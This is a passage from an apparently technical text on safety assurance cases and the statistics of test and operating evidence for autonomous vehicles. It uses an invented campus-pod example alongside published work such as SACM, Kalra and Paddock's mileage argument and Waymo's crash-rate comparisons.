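A reviewer should ask about the 41 people left out. The labellers may have struggled to label them because they were half hidden, which would also make them hard for the detector to spot. One late report among them would refute the claim. A sample of 2,000 pedestrians is far too small to establish a limit of 3 late reports in 100,000 conflicts, so this record supports only the claim about the recordings.

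### The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel

Unlike the notations described earlier, the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM) has a place for most of these entries. A metamodel defines which kinds of element a model can contain and how they can connect. The Object Management Group (OMG), a software standards body, publishes SACM. According to OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026), version 2.3 is the approved standard and version 2.4 is in beta.

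*Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (Wei, Kelly and colleagues, 2019), written by some of the metamodel's main contributors, explains how it works. A case has separate packages for the argument, the artefacts (the files and other items that support the argument) and terminology. In the pods' artefact package, the test log would be an Artifact, the test an Activity, the engineer a Participant and the replay method a Technique. An Event would record when somebody created or changed the log.

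In the argument package, an element called an ArtifactReference points to the log, and a link called AssertedEvidence connects that reference to the claim. An AssertedInference link connects one claim to another. Each claim also has a status, such as asserted, assumed, in need of support, or defeated by a counter-argument.

*Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM* (2020) explains that SACM treats the links as assertions too, so people can argue for or against them as they can with claims. A reviewer can accept that the dusk log is accurate and still dispute the link from the recordings to real conflicts, for instance because October evenings differ from June ones. A diagram with plain arrows would have no place to record that objection.

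Engineers can also link one artefact directly to another, such as a test plan to a test report. OMG warns that such a link can be ambiguous when nobody has said what each artefact is supposed to show, and considers explicit claims clearer. For example, "the plan supports the report" could mean that the plan covered the right conditions or only that the testers followed it.

The version that Wei, Kelly and colleagues described did not standardise how to point to a file outside the case. Each tool could do this in its own way, so links might break when a company moved its case to another tool. OMG's list of changes for version 2.4 includes support for references to other models and their elements, and for conflicting assessments of the same case, so a case could record a regulator's doubts alongside the developer's conclusion.

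### Tools that check the links

Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *ACCESS*, describe ACME, a tool they used to build an assurance case for an autonomous underwater vehicle. For each piece of evidence, an engineer enters the file's type, its location and a rule its contents must satisfy. ACME opens the file, checks its contents against the rule and marks the evidence if they fail.

One of these files is a spreadsheet of possible faults in the power supply of a proximity sensor. The rule calculates how much of the failure rate is under control, and requires more than 90 per cent:

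*1 − (rate of dangerous faults that no safety mechanism catches) / (failure rate of all safety-related parts)*

In the rows that Wei, Foster and colleagues published, 8.5 of the 129 failures per billion hours are uncovered, which gives a result of about 93 per cent. Most of the 129 come from a microcontroller whose error correction catches 99 per cent of its faults. If a designer removed the error correction, the uncovered rate would rise to 107.5 and the result would drop to 17 per cent. ACME would flag the evidence the next time someone ran the check.

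Three engineers each built assurance cases for the same two subsystems, one working by hand, one with general modelling software and one with ACME. The navigation unit took them 1,143, 502 and 105 minutes respectively. Only one engineer used each method, so some of the difference may be due to the engineers themselves. The comparison also measured time and the size of the cases but not whether they were correct. For the power supply, the engineer using ACME spent 4 minutes on the two steps that check the evidence and the case, which is long enough to run rules but not to read much of the evidence. The same steps took 380 minutes by hand.

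Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022), in *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, built a prototype for a factory vehicle that brakes when its camera detects an obstacle. If the vehicle moves to a factory with different corridors and speeds, the old argument might not hold. For example, the case includes the claim that false alarms are a nuisance but not a danger. This claim relies on the assumption that anything behind the vehicle keeps at least its own braking distance, so that it can stop in time if the vehicle brakes unnecessarily.

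Cheng and colleagues wrote this assumption as a formula and tagged its parts with terms such as "rear-agent" and "braking distance". When someone proposes a change that affects braking distances, a database query finds the evidence with that tag, and the tool shows in red whatever no longer holds. Collecting more data may be enough to fix the affected parts. But if the engineers replace a model that detects objects with one that labels every part of the image, people may have to rework the argument itself, because the new model can fail in different ways. The queries can find only items that someone has tagged, and Cheng and colleagues do not report how many affected items they miss.

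A third tool rewrites part of the argument. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) modelled a robot that inspects a nuclear store and used the program PRISM to calculate the probabilities of different outcomes. When the PRISM results change, their software regenerates the matching goals in the diagram, but engineers still have to link the results of the project's other verification tool by hand.

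Developers must also decide whether a link should lead to a fixed version of a file or to the newest one. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) recommends links that always lead to the newest version, combined with automatic analysis of what each change affects. This works well for a hazard list that engineers update every week, but it is risky for a test result, because a claim about build 4.2 could end up linked to a test of build 4.3. Links to the pods' test records should lead to fixed versions, with a warning when a newer one exists.

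### Replacing the camera

Suppose the supplier stops making camera A, and the company fits the sharper camera B. A search for all records that list camera A finds the dusk test and the matching tests for daylight and rain. The engineers then follow the links upwards from those records and check the other branches for anything that depends on the camera (the details are again invented).

| Claim | Dependence on the camera | What the engineers do |
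|---|---|---|
| The detector reports pedestrians in time in the daylight, dusk and rain recordings | The old camera made all the recordings | Reopen all three and make new recordings |
| Late detection in no more than 3 of 100,000 conflicts | Rests on those three claims | Reopen |
| Failure to stop after a timely report in no more than 2 of 100,000 | The brakes do not use the camera, but sharper images may take longer to process | Keep the brake tests, measure the delay again |
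| A person enters the pod's path within its stopping distance in no more than 2 of 100,000 | Pods use the camera to notice parked vans and slow down | Reopen |
| No more than 0.1 injury collisions per million kilometres after leaving the domain | Pods use the camera to recognise heavy rain | Reopen |
| No more than 10,000 conflicts per million kilometres | Observers counted these from the paths | Keep, unless the pods now drive differently |
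| Fewer than one injury collision per million kilometres | Calculated from the claims above | Reopen |

At 25 km/h, an extra tenth of a second of delay adds about 0.7 metres to the stopping distance. If that uses up the margin in the 12-metre rule, the engineers would also have to change the pass criterion for the detection tests.

The easiest mistake would be to rerun the detector on dusk set 7. Those pictures were taken with camera A, so the result would not show how the detector performs with camera B. The detector would probably pass again, however, and a tool that compared only build numbers and thresholds would mark the claim as supported. The engineers therefore need to record the camera as a property of the data as well as of the vehicle.

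A reopened claim may still be true, and the new camera may well be better. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act on the physical world, argues only that nobody can assume old evidence is still valid after a material change. The old results may still provide some support, although *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) describes the relevance of such results as uncertain once conditions change.

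### What software can check

| Software can check whether | People have to judge whether |
|---|---|
| Every claim at the bottom of the case has a record, and its files open | The record is relevant to the claim |
| The build in the record matches the build in service | A difference between builds matters |
| The result meets the threshold | The threshold is strict enough |
| The records include daylight, dusk and rain | Those recordings represent the conditions the pods will meet |
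| Subclaims written as formulas imply the claim above them | The formulas say what the engineers meant, and nothing is missing |

*Trusta* (Chen, Deng and Du, 2023) describes a tool that does the check in the last row. Engineers translate claims into formulas, optionally with a language model's help, and a solver looks for cases in which the subclaims are true but the parent claim is false. The researchers report that the tool quickly found subtle errors that people usually miss.

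A solver would also have accepted the first version of the pods' injury calculation, because it receives only the numbers and cannot detect that the engineers forgot people who step out from behind a van. When engineers convert a GSN diagram for Trusta, its contexts and assumptions become text descriptions, so the solver can also miss a doubtful assumption.

The formulas can also be wrong. *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (Ramakrishna, Hartsell and colleagues, 2020) presents a case for a remote-control car that has to keep a minimum distance from the car in front. The text requires the measured distance to stay above the minimum, but the printed formula reverses the two. This is probably a slip, and any reader who compares the formula with the text can spot it, but software given only the formula would check that the cars were too close together.

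Their tool draws on a table of evidence that records the conditions in which each part worked. The camera did best in even light, and the laser sensor, with a range of 12 metres, was reliable in small rooms. Such a table makes it harder to apply a result where those conditions don't hold. The developer still has to link each item to a claim and decide when there is enough evidence.

The checking tools can fail too. *An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice* (de la Vara, Borg and colleagues, 2016) points out that many industries require people to formally review a tool's output unless the tool itself has been approved. If a fault in the pod company's software hid half the records that list the camera, the engineers could put the pods back on the road with untested detection.

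### When the links are intact but the evidence is weak

A company can mislead readers even when every link works, most simply by linking only the good results. Suppose a detector would pass its test on only 30 per cent of new sets of recordings. If the engineers try five sets, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. They could then link a pass and leave out the failures. Numbering each test before it starts makes this harder, because a reviewer who is shown only test 5 can ask what happened in tests 1 to 4.

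Summaries cause a similar problem because they can hide which cases failed. A detector that finds 99.9 per cent of 2,000 pedestrians misses two. If both were wheelchair users, and the recordings contained only five wheelchair users, the detector missed 40 per cent of them. The reviewer needs a log of the result for each pedestrian to see this, and the recordings to check whether the labels in the log are right.

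One dataset can also appear in a case several times under different names. Dusk set 7 might supply the detection test, a separate report on the detector's accuracy, and the pedestrians in a simulation. The diagram would then show three pieces of evidence for the same claim. If the labellers had marked every pedestrian a metre too far away, all three would be wrong. Software can find the repetition if each record identifies its dataset. It can detect that two different datasets came from the same badly trained labellers only if the records also identify the labellers.

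The hardest fault to find is a genuine result that does not bear on the claim. Suppose the claim about detection in rain links to a track test in which the engineers hosed down the surface. The record is complete, the test is tagged "wet" and the pod passed. The result is good evidence about braking, but it doesn't support the claim about detection because no rain fell between the camera and the dummy.

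### The cost of upkeep

A safety case refers to many documents that change over time. De la Vara and colleagues surveyed 97 practitioners in 28 countries about how they work out which evidence a change affects. They most often did this entirely by hand, and their most frequent complaint was a lack of suitable tools. Most safety standards require this analysis but give only general guidance on how to do it. The survey is ten years old, but Abeywickrama and colleagues cite later research that still describes upkeep as largely manual, costly and error-prone.

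More links do not always help, because engineers will soon ignore warnings that come too often. If every pod record goes stale after "any hardware change", a new door handle will reopen the detection claims. But if the records list only the camera model, nobody will be warned when the company fits a new plastic cover over the lens. The engineers have to decide how broad to make each condition, and they will sometimes get it wrong.

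Abeywickrama and colleagues propose attaching an estimated cost to each piece of evidence in advance. After a change, engineers would sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, then plan the work by cost and importance to safety. The researchers have not yet built this part of their system. For the pods, recalculating the injury total takes minutes, but a new set of dusk recordings takes weeks because engineers can film for only an hour each evening. A company that knows this before it orders camera B can keep the old cameras in service until the recordings are ready.

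### Trade secrets and privacy

The records that make a case checkable also contain information that companies want to hide. A full test log would show competitors where the detector is weak. Chen, Deng and Du note that most work on real assurance cases remains unpublished, for reasons such as security and confidentiality. Wagner and Carlan, who work for a safety consultancy, argue that safety should not be a competitive advantage, and published the first nine levels of their argument template. But a template contains no test results, so it is much easier to publish than a log.

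SACM allows a company to disclose part of a case. Wei, Kelly and colleagues give the example of a train control system, where separate teams make the on-board and trackside equipment. Each team can reveal its top claim and keep the rest private, and a third case combines the two claims. The pods' camera supplier could likewise reveal only its claim about how quickly the camera delivers an image. The pod company would then have to trust the supplier or measure the delay itself. If evidence has to stay secret, an independent assessor or a regulator could inspect it in confidence.

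Privacy is harder to reconcile with open evidence, because the recordings show students who never agreed to take part in a test. Blurring their faces would protect them, but the detector might respond differently to blurred images, so the company can't assume the test results would stay the same. It could film volunteers instead, but people who know about the test may walk more carefully than students rushing to a lecture.

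The company may also have to delete recordings after a fixed period or when someone who appears in them asks. Deleting one file changes the fingerprint of the whole set, so the engineers would have to create a new version and run the test again. Once all the recordings are deleted, nobody can check the labels, and outsiders have to trust the log that supports the claim. To avoid this, the company could film a new set and repeat the test before it has to delete the old one.

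## Working out what test and operating data can support

A record can be complete and traceable but still too small to support its claim, as in the dusk test with 2,000 pedestrians. The company needs to calculate what a clean record can support, both for tests like this one and for the claim about injuries.

### The rule of three

Suppose the pods drive n kilometres without an injury collision. If their true rate is a constant r collisions per kilometre, and one collision makes another neither more nor less likely, the chance of this clean record is:

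*e^(−r × n)*

The higher the true rate, the less likely the clean record. At 95 per cent confidence, the engineers can rule out every rate that would produce such a record less than 5 per cent of the time. The chance reaches 5 per cent when r × n is about 3 (the natural logarithm of 20), so the upper limit on the rate is:

*r = 3 / n*

To bring this limit down to one per million kilometres, the pods have to drive 3 million kilometres without an injury collision. If the fleet drives 100,000 kilometres a month (another invented figure), that takes 30 months.

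If one collision occurs, the engineers must calculate the chance of one collision or none. This is e^(−m) × (1 + m), where m is the number of collisions they would expect over the distance. It falls to 5 per cent when m is about 4.7, so the pods must drive 4.7 million kilometres, which takes 47 months. If two collisions occur, they must drive 6.3 million kilometres.

The engineers should decide in advance when to stop counting. They might plan to stop at 3 million kilometres if there have been no collisions, and to continue to 4.7 million if there has been one. A fleet whose true collision rate is exactly at the limit would then have two chances to pass, raising its overall chance of passing from 5 to about 7.6 per cent.

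Pods that meet the claim can also fail the test. The engineers calculated a rate of 0.8 injury collisions per million kilometres. At that rate, the chance of completing 3 million kilometres without one is only 9 per cent, compared with 74 per cent at a rate of 0.1. The company can therefore expect to pass only if the pods are much safer than the claim requires, and an injury in the first year would not show that the claim is false.

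For the dusk recordings, the rule gives an upper limit of 3 late reports in 2,000, or 150 in 100,000. To lower that limit to the 3 in 100,000 that the detection claim allows, the engineers would need 100,000 pedestrians with no late reports.

### What the rule assumes, and what an update changes

The true rate will vary with the weather and the time of year. The rule still works, but the limit applies to the average rate over the kilometres the pods drove. If most of that driving was during the summer holidays, the average is a poor guide to the rate in October.

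The company also has to hear about every injury. If a third of injured pedestrians don't report their injuries, 3 million kilometres without a reported injury support a limit no lower than 1.5 injuries per million kilometres.

Collisions can also share a cause. A mistake in a new map might lead three pods to hit people on the same evening. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines how such correlations affect the amount of testing needed to support a claim. In its autonomous vehicle example, consecutive failures require more additional testing than the same number of failures spread out.

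Software updates cause the most trouble, because the claim is about one configuration. If the company installs a new build every month, no build accumulates more than 100,000 kilometres. A month with no injury collisions supports an upper limit of 30 per million kilometres, which is 30 times too high.

If the company added up the kilometres of all its builds, the result would again be an average. Over 3 million kilometres, a fleet exactly at the limit would have three expected collisions. If the newest build had ten times the permitted rate, it would contribute only one expected collision in its month on the road, and a long clean record could easily hide that. To count old kilometres towards a new build, the engineers need a separate argument that the new build is no worse.

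### Staging the conflicts

The pods have about one conflict every 100 kilometres, so 3 million kilometres contain about 30,000 conflicts. On a test track, engineers can stage conflicts with moving dummies instead of waiting for them. If the pod injures someone in one conflict in 10,000, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without doing so is:

*(1 − 1/10,000)^n*

This falls to 5 per cent after just under 30,000 trials. At 200 trials a day, the engineers would need five months instead of 30.

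Thirty thousand trials support such a low upper limit on the failure rate only if they are independent. If the engineers repeat each of 30 set-ups a thousand times, and the outcome depends almost entirely on the set-up, they have in effect tested only 30 conflicts. Their upper limit is then about one failure in ten.

The trials also have to include each type of conflict in the same proportion as in real operation. Suppose that a child runs out from between parked cars in 1 per cent of real conflicts, and that the pod hits the child in 5 per cent of these. If the engineers never stage this situation, the pod can pass every trial and still cause 5 injuries in 10,000 real conflicts, which is five times the limit.

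However, the company has little choice but to stage conflicts with wheelchair users, because at 100,000 kilometres a month the pods would take 250 years to have 30,000 real conflicts with them.

### The mileage argument of 2016

Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made the best-known calculation of this kind in *Driving to safety*. They asked how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate that they were as safe as human drivers. They took the American death rate for 2013, 1.09 per 100 million miles, and imagined 100 test vehicles driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

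| What the developer wants to show about deaths, at 95 per cent confidence | Miles | Time for 100 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if nobody dies in the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| The rate is lower than the human rate, if it is really 20 per cent lower | 5 billion | 225 years |
| The rate itself, to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 400 years |

Even after 5 billion miles, a fleet that really was 20 per cent safer would have only an even chance of passing the test. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before releasing their vehicles and would also need other methods. They were more hopeful about injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles might be enough if the vehicles performed perfectly.

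Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic is still right, but fleets have grown. When they wrote, Google's project had 55 vehicles and about 1.3 million autonomous miles. The project became Waymo, whose public safety data show 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Waymo drove these miles after deciding that its vehicles were safe enough to release, so the miles could not have informed that decision. A new company with a small fleet is still in the position Kalra and Paddock described.

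### Waymo's crash record

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is Waymo's most recent peer-reviewed comparison. It covers 56.7 million driverless miles and divides crashes into eleven types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* reports that the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

Waymo has since applied the same methods to all 271.3 million miles. The table gives the counts implied by its published rates. The ranges allow for chance in Waymo's own counts but treat the human benchmark as exact.

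| Crashes | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Waymo | Reduction, with 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79 to 85) |
| An airbag deploys in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77 to 85) |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% (85 to 97) |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85 to 99) |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance. The data show that Waymo's taxis have lower rates of crashes with any injury, with an airbag deployment and now with a serious injury than the average driver on the same kinds of streets.

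Deaths are still too rare for a meaningful comparison. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, about three people would die in 271 million miles of human driving. Even with no deaths over that distance, Waymo would fall just short of showing at 95 per cent confidence that it matched this rate. A single death would raise the upper confidence limit on its rate to about 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo counts deaths among serious injuries and does not report them separately, because it has too few miles for a meaningful test.

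Results for a single city can also be weak evidence. Waymo lists a 100 per cent reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about two such crashes over the same distance. A fleet as dangerous as those drivers would have none about 15 per cent of the time.

The pods' record will stay short for years. Human drivers in Waymo's cities would have about one injury crash with a pedestrian every 4.7 million kilometres. The pods would need about 14 million kilometres without one to show that they do as well, which would take nearly 12 years. (A campus also has many more pedestrians per kilometre than a city street, so the company would be setting itself a harder test.)

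### How Waymo builds the benchmark

The intervals do not account for errors in the benchmark. Waymo takes human crash counts from police reports and human mileage from state records for the areas where it operates. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. It counts every crash in which one of its taxis hit something or was hit, regardless of fault, unless the taxi was parked.

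Drivers do not report every injury crash to the police, so Waymo adjusts the benchmark for the estimated 32 per cent that go unreported. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82 per cent. The 32 per cent figure is a national estimate, and reporting may differ between cities.

The reduction in crashes relative to human drivers also varies by location. Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.86 in Los Angeles, compared with human benchmarks of 6.71 and 2.49. The reduction is therefore 90 per cent in San Francisco and 65 per cent in Los Angeles, and the gap is mostly due to the different benchmarks.

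Comparisons of crash rates can also go wrong when one rate counts crashes and the other counts crashed vehicles. An American crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average. Dividing human crashes by the miles of all human-driven vehicles, but counting every Waymo vehicle in a crash, would therefore make Waymo look nearly twice as bad as it is. To avoid this, Waymo counts crashed vehicles for both its own fleet and human drivers.

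Critics can still object to several choices. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers because, Waymo explains, nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the mileage records do not allow an adjustment for time of day. Waymo also pools data from all its software releases, so the result is an average over versions, like the pods' combined record.

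Taxis sometimes drive empty, so they have fewer people aboard who could be injured. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes have fallen about as much as injury crashes. This supports the overall result well, but it does not show how much of the reduction in injuries comes from empty seats.

### An independent check

The most obvious objection is that Waymo did the analysis. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) made a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers. The study used federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles.

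Companies have had to report minor scrapes that ordinary drivers would not report to the police. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles and kept the 22 per cent that they judged a reasonable person would have reported. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo vehicles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

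This method depends on judgement, but the researchers would have had to overlook about 140 reportable crashes for the two rates to be equal. Teoh and colleagues also found that Waymo's vehicles were 40 per cent less likely than human drivers to be hit from behind, so Waymo's fleet does not resemble the one Koopman and Widen imagined, whose vehicles other drivers keep hitting.

The results for individual cities are less uniform. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little, its rate was 4 per cent higher. The San Francisco reduction is much smaller than Waymo's own figure of 90 per cent, but the IIHS figure covers an earlier period and includes crashes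 that only damaged property. For injury crashes in all four cities together, IIHS found a reduction of 81 per cent, very close to Waymo's figure.

Both analyses rely on mileage data that Waymo publishes voluntarily and other companies do not publish. IIHS wants better national data, partly because researchers cannot keep reading every crash report by hand as fleets grow.

### Starting from a prior belief

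The calculations so far have used only the kilometres driven. The pod company's engineers have also tested the brakes, analysed the hazards and perhaps fitted an independent obstacle sensor. Bayesian inference combines such knowledge with the driving record. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible collision rate, and updates these probabilities as results come in.

The meaning of "95 per cent confidence" changes too. It now means a 95 per cent probability that the rate is below the limit, given the prior and the record, rather than a cap on how often a bad fleet would pass the test.

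Nobody can justify a probability for every possible failure rate. When failures are rare, there is too little driving data to correct a bad prior, so a prior chosen for mathematical convenience can determine the result. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) propose conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only a partial prior. Engineers choose a design goal well below the limit and state how confident they are that the system meets it. They also state the lowest failure rate that is physically possible, which is above zero because a tyre can burst on any vehicle.

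Many priors fit these statements. The method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim. For a record without failures, this prior puts all the belief exactly at the goal and all the doubt at the limit, because a rate at the limit is the hardest unacceptable rate to detect by driving. If b is the belief, g the goal, L the limit and n the distance, then:

*confidence = b × e^(−g × n) / [b × e^(−g × n) + (1 − b) × e^(−L × n)]*

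As n grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks faster than the first, and the confidence rises towards 1.

Zhao and colleagues applied this to Kalra and Paddock's problem. If the developers are 90 per cent sure beforehand that their vehicle is 100 times safer than a human driver, they need 69 million miles without a death to be 95 per cent confident that it is at least as safe as a human. This is a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. If they are only 10 per cent sure beforehand, they need 476 million.

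For the pods, the same formula gives these distances.

| What the engineers believe before the pods drive | Injury-free kilometres needed |
|---|---|
| 90 per cent sure that the rate is at most 0.01 per million km | 0.75 million |
| 90 per cent sure that the rate is at most 0.8 per million km | 3.7 million |
| 10 per cent sure that the rate is at most 0.01 per million km | 5.2 million |
| No prior belief, using the rule of three | 3 million |

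The second row uses the engineers' own estimate of 0.8, which gives them no advantage over the rule of three because a clean record hardly distinguishes a fleet at 0.8 from one at 1. The method saves a lot of driving only when the engineers have good reason to believe that the pods are far better than they need to be. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly concludes that the method can make road testing feasible if confidence is already fairly high.

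So the belief needs its own evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how many similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to be free of dangerous faults. They think this is most realistic for a simple safety subsystem, such as one that only stops the vehicle, because engineers can verify it by conventional methods. Without such evidence, "90 per cent sure" is the kind of estimate Rae and Alexander distrust, made by people who have never found out whether their estimates were right.

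The method requires many more miles when there are collisions. Zhao and colleagues consider a fleet with 43 deaths, the number expected in Kalra and Paddock's 5-billion-mile example. With the 90 per cent belief as the starting point, the fleet would have to drive 79 billion miles to support the same claim.

They also calculate how far old evidence carries over to a new software version. After 69 million miles without a death, developers who are certain that the new version is no worse need no further driving. If they are 99 per cent sure, they need another 19 million miles. If they are 80 per cent sure, they need 170 million, more than the original version needed, because they no longer have a strong belief that the vehicle meets the design goal.

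### When simulated driving counts as evidence

Simulation can supply far more conflicts than a test track. Zhao and colleagues reported in 2020 that Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles, about 500 times as many as its vehicles had driven on roads. Waymo (2020) describes how engineers can replay recorded trips with new software in control, or simulate what would have happened if a safety driver had not taken over on the road.

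Both uses require a guess about how other people would have behaved. In a simple replay, pedestrians follow their recorded paths whatever the new software does. A student who jumped back from the old pod will jump back from the new one, even if it gives her less warning. The simulator would then record the encounter as safe when it might have ended in an injury.

The pod engineers could check how far to trust the simulator by recreating 300 track trials in it and comparing the results. They should choose trials that nobody used to adjust the simulator. Suppose the simulator and the track agree every time on whether the pod hits the dummy. By the rule of three, they could still disagree in up to 1 per cent of trials, while the injury limit is one in 10,000 conflicts. Showing agreement at that level would take 30,000 real trials, which the simulator was meant to make unnecessary.

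The engineers can learn more from each trial by comparing measurements instead of outcomes. If the simulated stopping position is always within 30 centimetres of the real one, they could count every simulated stop with less than half a metre to spare as a collision. This assumes that the simulator's errors are no larger in the rare, violent situations that matter most, so they should choose many of their track trials from those situations.

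More simulated driving does not correct an error in the simulator. Suppose a pod travelling at 25 km/h brakes at 4 m/s² on a wet path, but the simulator uses 4.5 m/s². Every simulated stopping distance is about 70 centimetres too short. A million simulated conflicts would give a very precise collision rate, but it would be too low. The engineers could vary the braking strength over the range they measured on the track and report the worst result.

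The simulations also have to cover the situations the pods will meet. Favarò and colleagues describe how Waymo examines its coverage of situations that could cause serious injuries, including how often it still discovers new ones. The pod engineers could use their recordings to estimate how often new kinds of conflict will appear. If 12 kinds of conflict each appear exactly once among 4,000 recorded conflicts, a standard statistical estimate is that about 12 in 4,000 future conflicts, or 30 in 10,000, will be of a kind the engineers have not yet seen. The pods would have to handle most of these safely to stay within the limit.

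Waymo simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but a collection of human crashes does not include mistakes that only a computer would make.

The best check on the whole method is to predict a collision rate before release and compare it with the rate observed afterwards. Favarò and colleagues describe this as part of Waymo's approach. Outsiders could repeat the check if Waymo published each prediction, with its expected range of error, before the miles it covers were driven.

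### Near misses as substitutes for crashes

Near misses are much more common than injuries, so counting them may be a faster way to learn. Suppose the company counts a near miss whenever a pod travelling at more than 10 km/h passes within a metre of a person. In a million kilometres, it records 200 near misses and no injuries.

To turn 200 near misses into an injury rate, the engineers need to know how many near misses occur for each injury. Their own data give only an upper limit of 3 injuries in 200 near misses. Multiplying this by 200 near misses per million kilometres gives an upper limit of 3 injuries per million kilometres, which is what the rule of three gives without the near-miss data. The near-miss data help only if the ratio comes from another source.

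Waymo's record suggests that borrowing the ratio from human-driven shuttles could mislead the company. Human drivers in Waymo's benchmark have about 18 injury crashes for each one that causes a serious injury or death. At that ratio, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would include about 10 serious ones. They included 3, and chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap. (The true number may be higher, because Waymo leaves out cases for which it could not obtain the police report.) The human ratio overestimated Waymo's serious crashes, but it would underestimate them for a system that is gentle in most encounters and occasionally fails to brake at all.

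Engineers can also estimate the number of collisions from how quickly near misses become rarer as they get closer. Suppose the pods have 800 encounters in which a collision is less than 2 seconds away, 200 with less than 1.5 seconds and 50 with less than 1 second. The number falls to a quarter with each half-second, so the engineers might predict about 12 encounters below half a second and 3 contacts. But the pattern may not continue, because many people step aside at the last moment, and an emergency brake that acts one second before impact would change the numbers below that point.

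Waymo simulates how near collisions might have ended instead of using a fixed ratio, and Favarò and colleagues include the results in Waymo's predicted collision rate. The simulation uses the details of each event, such as speed and distance, but any error in the simulator carries over into the prediction.

Developers have also used disengagements, in which a safety driver takes over from the software. Zhao and colleagues argue that a falling rate of disengagements can help a company plan its testing but should not support a safety claim. Drivers may take over less often because the software has improved, or because they have come to trust it.

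Near misses are most informative about conflicts in which the pod sees a person but reacts late. They are much less informative about people the pod does not see, because those encounters never enter the log if the pod's own detector measures the distances.

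## Assessing confidence in the whole argument

Each branch of the pod company's case has its own evidence, such as detection recordings or brake tests. An assessor still has to judge how strongly all the evidence together justifies believing the main claim, that the pods have fewer than one injury collision per million kilometres. This is the assessor's confidence in the claim, and researchers have proposed many ways to calculate it.

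### What a confidence of 0.93 means

Suppose an assessor is 0.93 confident in the claim that the collision rate is below the limit. The remaining 0.07 is the assessor's doubt about that claim, but Diemert and Weber (2025), in *Certus*, warn that non-experts may take it to be the probability of system failure. If the claim is false, the true rate could be 1.2 or 50 injuries per million kilometres. Even at 50, the chance of an injury on a two-kilometre trip would be 1 in 10,000.

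High confidence in a claim does not imply low risk. The company could be 0.99 confident that the pods injure fewer than 1,000 people per million kilometres, but that limit is too high to justify allowing them on the campus.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, compare confidence to a weather forecaster's record. If a forecaster predicts sun all day, and such forecasts have been wrong one time in 20, confidence in the forecast is 95 per cent. The same figure would apply to a forecast of rain.

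The claim about the pods has a confidence level of 95 per cent, but this covers only chance variation in the driving record. An assessor's confidence in the whole argument should also reflect other doubts, such as whether some injuries went unreported.

### Why strong parts can make a weak whole

If a claim needs several independent subclaims to be true, the simplest rule is to multiply the confidence in each. For twenty subclaims at 0.99, this gives:

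*0.99^20 = 0.82*

A more cautious rule adds up the doubts about the subclaims. If there are twenty subclaims, each with a doubt of 0.01, the total doubt is 0.20 and the confidence is at least 0.80, even if the subclaims are not independent.

Under either rule, a more detailed case can score lower. Suppose the engineers rate five subclaims at 0.99 each, which multiply to 0.95, then divide each into four narrower ones, examine them separately and rate each of those at 0.99 too. The total falls to 0.82, although the pods are the same and the company knows more about them. In principle, the engineers should rate the narrower subclaims higher, and 0.9975 for each would bring the total back to 0.95, but few people can tell whether they are 99 or 99.75 per cent sure.

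These rules also cover only the subclaims that someone has written down, and the engineers' first four subclaims left out people who step from behind a van. To account for possible omissions, the engineers have to rate their confidence in the side-claim that nothing is missing, and they have much less evidence for that than for the subclaim about the brakes.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain statements, with arrows showing which ones depend on which. Engineers supply a probability for each statement under every combination of true and false among the statements it depends on. Software then calculates how an observation, such as a passed test, changes the probabilities of the other statements.

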